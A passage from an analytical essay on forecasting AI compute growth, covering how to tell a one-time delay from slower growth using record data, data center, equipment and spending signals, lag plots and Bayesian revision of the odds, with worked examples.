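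Epoch AI calls the wider range illustrative. Treating it as a rough 90% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 in log growth. Future growth would have to fall to about twofold a year to be two standard deviations below the old rate, even if a forecaster could measure it perfectly. The records grew 3.7-fold a year from the first to the fifth and 3.2-fold a year from the fifth to the ninth, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

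A list of records also hides delays, because a late site leaves a longer gap before the next record instead of producing a low value. The plateau that Epoch AI expects until late 2027 would add no points to a regression on records, so the fitted slope would not change until the plateau ended. A forecaster can make the plateau visible by writing down the current record at the end of every quarter, whether or not it has changed.

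These quarterly values will normally be below a line through the records, because the line keeps rising while a record stands. On an average day between August 2024 and May 2026, the current record was about 55 days old, so a lag of nearly two months is normal for this series.

Picking the largest site also favors overestimates. If several sites are about the same size, the one with the highest estimate becomes the record. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, so analysts may find more sites, and a new find can change an old record. This effect is probably small because the search had concentrated on the largest sites.

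### The tenfold trend of 2018

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. Its headline figure was a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program.

Growth did not continue at that rate. In Epoch AI's table, the largest training run as of May 2018 used 8.7 × 10²¹ operations, for an image model called ResNeXt-101. Tenfold annual growth from there would have reached 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations by July 2025, about 270 times the compute of Grok 4. The actual increase was 4.6-fold a year.

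The slowdown may have started before OpenAI published the trend. By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 11-fold a year between AlexNet and GNMT, a Google translation model from September 2016. It then grew only 2.9-fold a year until GPT-3 in May 2020, and about 4.2-fold a year from there to Grok 4. But choosing GNMT as the breakpoint after looking at the data can make a break look dramatic, which is the problem Zivot and Andrews raised. Three of these four models were also the largest of their time by a wide margin, so slightly different endpoints would give very different growth rates.

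Epoch AI found that compute for models among the ten largest at release grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. It concluded that growth at the frontier had slowed to match the overall trend. It also tested all notable models for an increase in slope or a sudden jump, but neither clearly fitted better than a single exponential.

Later estimates have also changed the old data. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies roughly 1.4 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times less, perhaps because the two estimates count different parts of the work. With Epoch AI's figure, growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero was 4.2-fold a year, close to the present trend. Revising one data point can therefore remove most of the apparent slowdown, at least when the earlier trend is a line drawn between those two models.

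### Training runs that developers do not disclose

Missing models can make growth look slower than it is. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes only publicly announced models, and its compute trends use only those whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. As developers disclose less, the largest runs are the most likely to drop out of the data.

Grok 4 shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run, so the record has not grown for 17 months. If it had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be nearly ten times higher. A complete halt in construction would leave the same gap. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept expanding their compute rapidly, so it is more likely that larger runs have taken place and outsiders can't estimate how much compute those runs used.

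If developers are less likely to disclose compute for bigger models, the missing values tend to be the high ones, and a better regression can't fix this. More data from smaller models only make the wrong slope look more precise. For recent years, data on chips and buildings are more reliable because satellite images and financial reports cover companies that disclose nothing about their models.

### The TOP500 slowdown

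The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives a longer record of a change of slope. The combined speed of its 500 machines grew from just over 1 trillion operations a second in June 1993 to 223 quadrillion in June 2013, or about 1.8-fold a year. By June 2023 it had reached 5.24 quintillion, an average of about 1.4-fold a year over those ten years.

In logs, this is a fall of 0.29 a year, almost exactly the same as a fall from fourfold to threefold growth. After ten years, the total was about 5% of what the old trend implied and lagged it by nearly five years. Compute had not returned to the old trend, so this was slower growth, not a long delay followed by catch-up.

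By June 2014, the list's total was already well below the old trend, at 274 quadrillion operations a second instead of about 410. A year later it was less than half of what the trend implied. However, June 2013 was a high starting point because a new Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, had just joined the list and supplied 15% of the total. An analyst at the time could have attributed the next year's weak growth to a pause after an unusually large machine.

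Tianhe-2 then stayed in first place for three years, so the record speed stayed flat while the combined total kept rising. Sunway TaihuLight, which replaced Tianhe-2 in June 2016, was almost three times as fast. The record therefore made the slowdown look like a stop followed by a strong recovery, and the combined total gave a much better idea of the new growth rate.

The list also depends on owners submitting their machines, and many companies don't. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year), faster than that of traditional supercomputers. Much of the world's new computing power therefore went into machines that the TOP500 covers poorly. The change of slope is real for the machines on the list, but it overstates any slowdown in computing as a whole.

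## Early signs, and how to revise a forecast

It can take two years or more to tell a one-time delay from slower growth using compute totals, so forecasters need earlier evidence. Companies schedule new chips, order electrical transformers and set budgets long before these decisions affect total compute. A lasting change in growth should therefore show up first in those schedules, orders and budgets.

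| Sign | After a one-time delay | Under slower growth | Where to look | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between chip generations | Returns to normal | Keeps widening | Nvidia's results, supplier reports | Rubin on time, Kyber rack reportedly over a year late |
| Slips of sites due in successive years | About equally long | Longer each year | Epoch AI's site timelines | Share late rising, length of slips unclear |
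| Transformer lead times | Rise once, then level off | Keep rising | Energy research firms | Long, roughly stable since early 2025 |
| Turbine lead times | Rise once, then level off | Keep rising | Manufacturers' order books | Three to four years, direction unclear |
| Memory supply | Shortage eases | Shortage persists | Contract prices, bank research | Very tight |
| Waits for grid connections | Rise once, then level off | Keep rising | Grid operators' queues | Seven to ten years in some cities |
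| Orders | Postponed | Canceled and not replaced | Company filings, trade press | Mostly postponed or passed to other buyers |
| Spending plans | Kept | Cut | Quarterly results and forecasts | Raised |

Spending and chip dates currently fit a one-time delay, or no delay, better than slower growth. The data on sites and equipment are harder to interpret.

### Chip generations and cohorts of sites

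The lag grows if each chip generation slips by more than the one before. The gap between Nvidia's generations was shorter before Rubin than before Blackwell, so releases up to Rubin show no sign of slower growth.

The evidence on the following generation is mixed. Kyber is reportedly delayed, and Tom's Hardware expects a larger system, which would join eight racks with optical links, to be late or to ship only in small numbers. But *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites sources in Taiwan's supply chain who thought Nvidia's chip roadmap was unlikely to change. The most useful date to watch is the release of the Rubin Ultra chip, due in 2027. The gap between chips stays the same if Rubin Ultra ships that year in the older racks, but widens by about a year if it has to wait for Kyber.

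For data centers, the equivalent comparison is between cohorts, each made up of the sites due in a given year. About 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late, and Sightline expected the share to be 30% to 50% for 2026. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same range in July and attributed it to a firm called Currence. The two estimates should not be counted separately, because Currence's counts of sites and gigawatts match those Sightline published in February.

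The lag can shrink even as the share of late sites rises. If 26% of one cohort is six months late and 40% of the next is three months late, the delays are equivalent to the whole trend slipping by about 1.6 months in the first cohort and 1.2 in the second. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how long the delays are, measured from the original dates. According to Patrizio, another 10% of projects quietly postponed their opening dates in 2025, and a forecaster who checked only the newest dates would have counted these as on time.

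Epoch AI's site timelines are the best public source for this, and now cover 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute in September, when there were 86 sites, up from 26% in June. The added sites may be smaller or have less experienced developers, so comparisons between cohorts should use the same kinds of site. Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so the true slips may be somewhat longer.

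Unfinished sites cause a more serious problem because their delays are still growing. An average over finished sites leaves out the worst delays in the newest cohort and makes it look punctual. A fairer comparison uses the share of sites in each cohort that opened no more than six months late. That figure will be available for the complete 2026 cohort in mid-2027.

### Lead times for equipment and power

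Buyers can work around a long lead time by ordering earlier, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Whether lead times are rising or falling therefore matters more than how long they are. Rising lead times suggest that orders are growing faster than deliveries, but falling lead times can mean either that factories have expanded or that buyers have given up.

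Transformers have the best-documented lead times. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) puts it at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, after falling by 10 weeks in a single quarter. Lead times for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid also fell slightly, to 143 weeks, while those for several smaller kinds of equipment rose.

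More recent figures are hard to compare with these. In May 2026 pv magazine (2026) quoted analysts at the consulting firm PwC, who put lead times for high-capacity units at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. PwC's four years is a maximum, so the gap between it and the 128-week average doesn't show that lead times rose. The best available evidence on whether they are rising or falling is from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who wrote in June that equipment lead times had "stabilized somewhat" over the past year.

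New factories may help. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer manufacturing capacity to open in 2026, although data centers will have to share the output with the rest of the power system. A shortage of one part can still delay finished transformers. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector that large transformers need.

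The only recent figure for turbines gives the backlog at one point in time, not how it is changing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, is fully booked on its main equipment lines for the next three to four years. They also report waits of seven to ten years for grid connections in several metropolitan areas. That is longer than the four to seven years Ambition Capital gave for core AI markets, but the two ranges may cover different places, so they don't show that waits have grown.

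Grid queues are an especially noisy sign. Requests from large US power users rose from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to more than a terawatt by June 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the vast majority speculative. Speculative requests slowed when Texas began to require proof of control over a site and a study fee of at least $100,000. A queue could therefore shrink because the rules became stricter, even if developers build just as much as before.

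Memory prices are easier to follow than memory lead times. The pricing power that Jefferies described in 2026 suggests that supply is still very tight. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next fiscal year. A fall in memory prices while AI companies kept buying more chips would be good evidence that the shortage was temporary.

### Orders and spending plans

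When a company postpones an order, the compute usually still arrives. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI can make up the delay if the sites already due in 2028 keep their dates. If those sites move to 2029, that part of OpenAI's capacity will have a fixed lag of about a year.

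The Stargate partners have also halted data centers in the UK and Norway and declined to expand their main site in Abilene, Texas, according to MEED. But Epoch AI's June projections included a separate Crusoe expansion at Abilene, so a customer's withdrawal does not always remove capacity from the world total.

The same is true of equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most canceled projects had never ordered any, and when a real order is canceled, a manufacturer with a three- or four-year queue gives the slot to the next buyer, which speeds up another developer. Buyers of on-site power equipment commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold their place. If manufacturers accepted smaller deposits or could not fill their slots, that would show a weakening of demand that announcements of canceled projects do not.

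A low rate of construction starts is weaker evidence. MEED cites a database in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not begun construction. But getting from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, so many of these projects could be on a normal schedule.

Spending plans are currently the clearest early sign. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. If chips keep improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar, Nvidia would supply 2.6 times as much new computing power as the year before, close to the worldwide trend of 2.5 times. If Nvidia charged 10% more for the same chips, the figure would fall to about 2.4 times.

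Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, according to Shilov. These would be expensive to escape, so they are stronger evidence of future capacity than a sales forecast, which is not a firm order. Together, the forecast and the commitments make a sharp slowdown in new capacity before 2028 less likely. They are much weaker evidence about later years, when analysts expect the largest cloud companies' spending to level off.

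### The lag plot

Once new compute figures arrive, a lag plot shows the kind of delay more clearly than a growth chart. It plots D(t) over time, where D(t) is the date of each observation minus the date on which the old trend would have reached that level. The line is flat for a fixed lag, rises under slower growth and falls during catch-up.

The next table shows an invented series. The developer had 1 million H100-equivalents on January 1, 2027, and its old trend was fourfold growth a year.

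| Date of observation | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Old trend reached this level in | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | 1.0 | January 2027 | 0 |
| April 1, 2027 | 1.3 | March 2027 | 0.7 |
| July 1, 2027 | 1.4 | Late March 2027 | 3.1 |
| October 1, 2027 | 1.6 | Early May 2027 | 4.9 |
| January 1, 2028 | 2.2 | Late July 2027 | 5.2 |
| April 1, 2028 | 3.2 | Early November 2027 | 4.9 |
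| July 1, 2028 | 4.4 | Late January 2028 | 5.2 |
| October 1, 2028 | 6.1 | Late April 2028 | 5.3 |

The old trend reached 1.6 million in 0.34 years (log 1.6 / log 4). The actual series took 0.75 years, reaching it in October 2027, so the lag is 0.41 years, or 4.9 months.

A forecaster looking at the plot in October 2027 would see the lag rising steeply, which fits both a temporary stoppage and slower growth. Over the following year the lag stays between 4.9 and 5.3 months, so the delay is a one-time delay. If growth had settled at threefold a year after October 2027, the lag would have reached 7.4 months by October 2028. To bring the lag back to zero by then, the developer would have needed about sevenfold growth over that year.

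Small movements in the line don't mean much. A 10% error in one compute estimate moves the lag by about 0.8 months when the trend grows fourfold a year, and by about 1.2 months when it grows 2.5-fold.

The plot also depends on the assumed growth factor. If the old trend was really 3.5-fold and the forecaster used fourfold, the lag would rise by more than a month a year even if nothing were late. Plotting a year or two of data from before the slip can reveal this error. If those points already slope upward, the assumed growth factor is too high.

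### Revising the odds

The lag plot shows a shape, but a forecast also needs probabilities. Suppose a developer on a fourfold trend gets its chips late, and the forecaster gives a 70% chance to a one-time delay of six months and a 30% chance to a fall to threefold growth. A year later, compute is estimated at 72% of the old trend, with a standard error of 0.25 in natural logs, or a factor of about 1.28 either way.

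Bayes' rule multiplies each scenario's starting probability by how likely the observation would be in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, that likelihood is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the observed and predicted values on that scale.

| Step | Six-month delay | Threefold growth |
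|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 30% |
| Predicted share of trend after one year | 50% | 75% |
| Natural log of the predicted share | −0.693 | −0.288 |
| Distance from the observed log, −0.329 | 0.365 | 0.041 |
| Distance in standard errors (z) | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| Relative likelihood, e^(−z²/2) | 0.345 | 0.987 |
| Starting probability × likelihood | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| Revised probability | 45% | 55% |

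The observation is 2.9 times as likely under slower growth as under the six-month delay, which lowers the probability of the delay from 70% to about 45%. A more precise measurement, with a standard error of 0.15, would have lowered it to 11%.

The next table gives the resulting forecasts. Compute is in multiples of its level when the trouble began. Dates count from the observation, which came a year later, so "1 year" means two years after the trouble began.

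| Time from now | Old trend | Six-month delay (45%) | Threefold growth (55%) | Weighted average | Average as share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 | 53% |
| 3 years | 256 | 128 | 81 | 102 | 40% |
| 5 years | 4,096 | 2,048 | 729 | 1,320 | 32% |

The average is a reasonable summary after one year but misleading after five, when it is about 1,320 times the starting compute and neither scenario is close to that figure. Judged by the average, a project that needed 1,000 times the starting compute would seem to have enough, but it would have enough in only one scenario, which has a 45% chance. The average also gives a misleading picture of growth. It grows about 3.5-fold a year between the first and third years and 3.6-fold a year after that, although growth does not speed up in either scenario, because the faster-growing scenario makes up more and more of the average.

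These forecasts treat the 0.25 as measurement error, so each scenario continues from its own predicted level. If compute really is at 72% of trend because of lasting shocks, both scenarios should start from that level. The delay scenario would then stay at 72% of trend, and the threefold scenario would fall to 17% after five years.

The revision also depends heavily on the assumption that a delay would last exactly six months. A three-month delay would put compute at 71% of trend, which fits the observation slightly better than slower growth does. If the forecaster had split the original 70% equally between three-month and six-month delays, the revised probabilities would be 46% for three months, 16% for six months and 39% for slower growth, so a one-time delay would still be the more likely explanation. The 45:55 result therefore holds only if other evidence, such as delivery dates, has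 already established that any one-time delay would last six months.

Waiting another year for a second reading would hardly help. By then, in the original two scenarios, compute would be at 50% of trend with the delay and 56% with slower growth, because the loss from slower growth would have almost caught up with the loss from the delay. Even a reading of exactly 56% would raise the probability of slower growth only from 55% to 58%, if its error is independent of the first reading's.

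The early signs can be more informative in that period. Suppose the forecaster thinks the gap before the next chip generation has a 60% chance of widening under slower growth and a 30% chance after a one-time delay. If the gap widens, the odds of slower growth double, and the probability of slower growth rises from 55% to 71%. If the gap holds, that probability falls to 41%. The 60% and 30% are guesses, but writing them down before the news arrives makes it harder to adjust them to fit a preferred conclusion.

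Signs that share a cause should not each count in full. Waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections can all lengthen for the same reason, such as a surge in demand for power. If each sign alone favors slower growth by 1.5 to 1, treating the three as independent would raise the probability of slower growth from 55% to 80%. If they all reflect the same surge, the probability should rise only to about 65%.

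### Counting the same delay twice

A forecaster can easily count a single delay twice by lowering both the starting level and the growth rate. Suppose compute grows fourfold in each of two years, then only twofold in the third because of a six-month delay. Average growth over the three years is 3.2-fold a year. Extending the reduced level at that rate would put compute at 25% of the old trend three years later. If the delay is a one-time event, growth returns to fourfold a year and the correct figure is 50%.

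A forecaster can be right to both add a one-time delay and lower the growth rate if the two changes have separate causes, such as a late chip generation followed by smaller budgets. The forecaster then needs evidence for the smaller budgets, and the late chips don't provide it.

Another mistake is to subtract a delay that the historical trend already includes. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year while data centers usually open three months late, and the usual delay then rises to five months. A forecaster should subtract only the additional two months, which puts compute at 79% of the trend. Subtracting all five would put it at 56%.

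Before making any correction, the forecaster has to find out which delays the baseline already includes. The full five-month correction should be applied only to forecasts that add up the dates developers have announced. Forecasts that already discount some announcements, such as SemiAnalysis's, need only part of it. Growth rates need the same check. If every past chip generation was late, the historical growth factor already reflects those delays, and only longer delays are a reason to lower it.

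Extrapolating from one quarter of late deliveries is also risky. In the invented series, compute grew by only 8% between April and July 2027, equivalent to 1.35-fold a year. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of 2.0 million H100-equivalents for October 2028, a third of the 6.1 million the developer actually had.

Real quarterly figures vary almost as much. Wheatley reports that Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the quarter after its October results, 12% more than in the quarter before. Four quarters at that rate would be about 60% growth, well below the roughly 90% year-over-year growth that Nvidia expected. Broadcom's figures err on the high side. Epoch AI found that TPU computing power doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which would be sixteenfold growth if it continued for a year.
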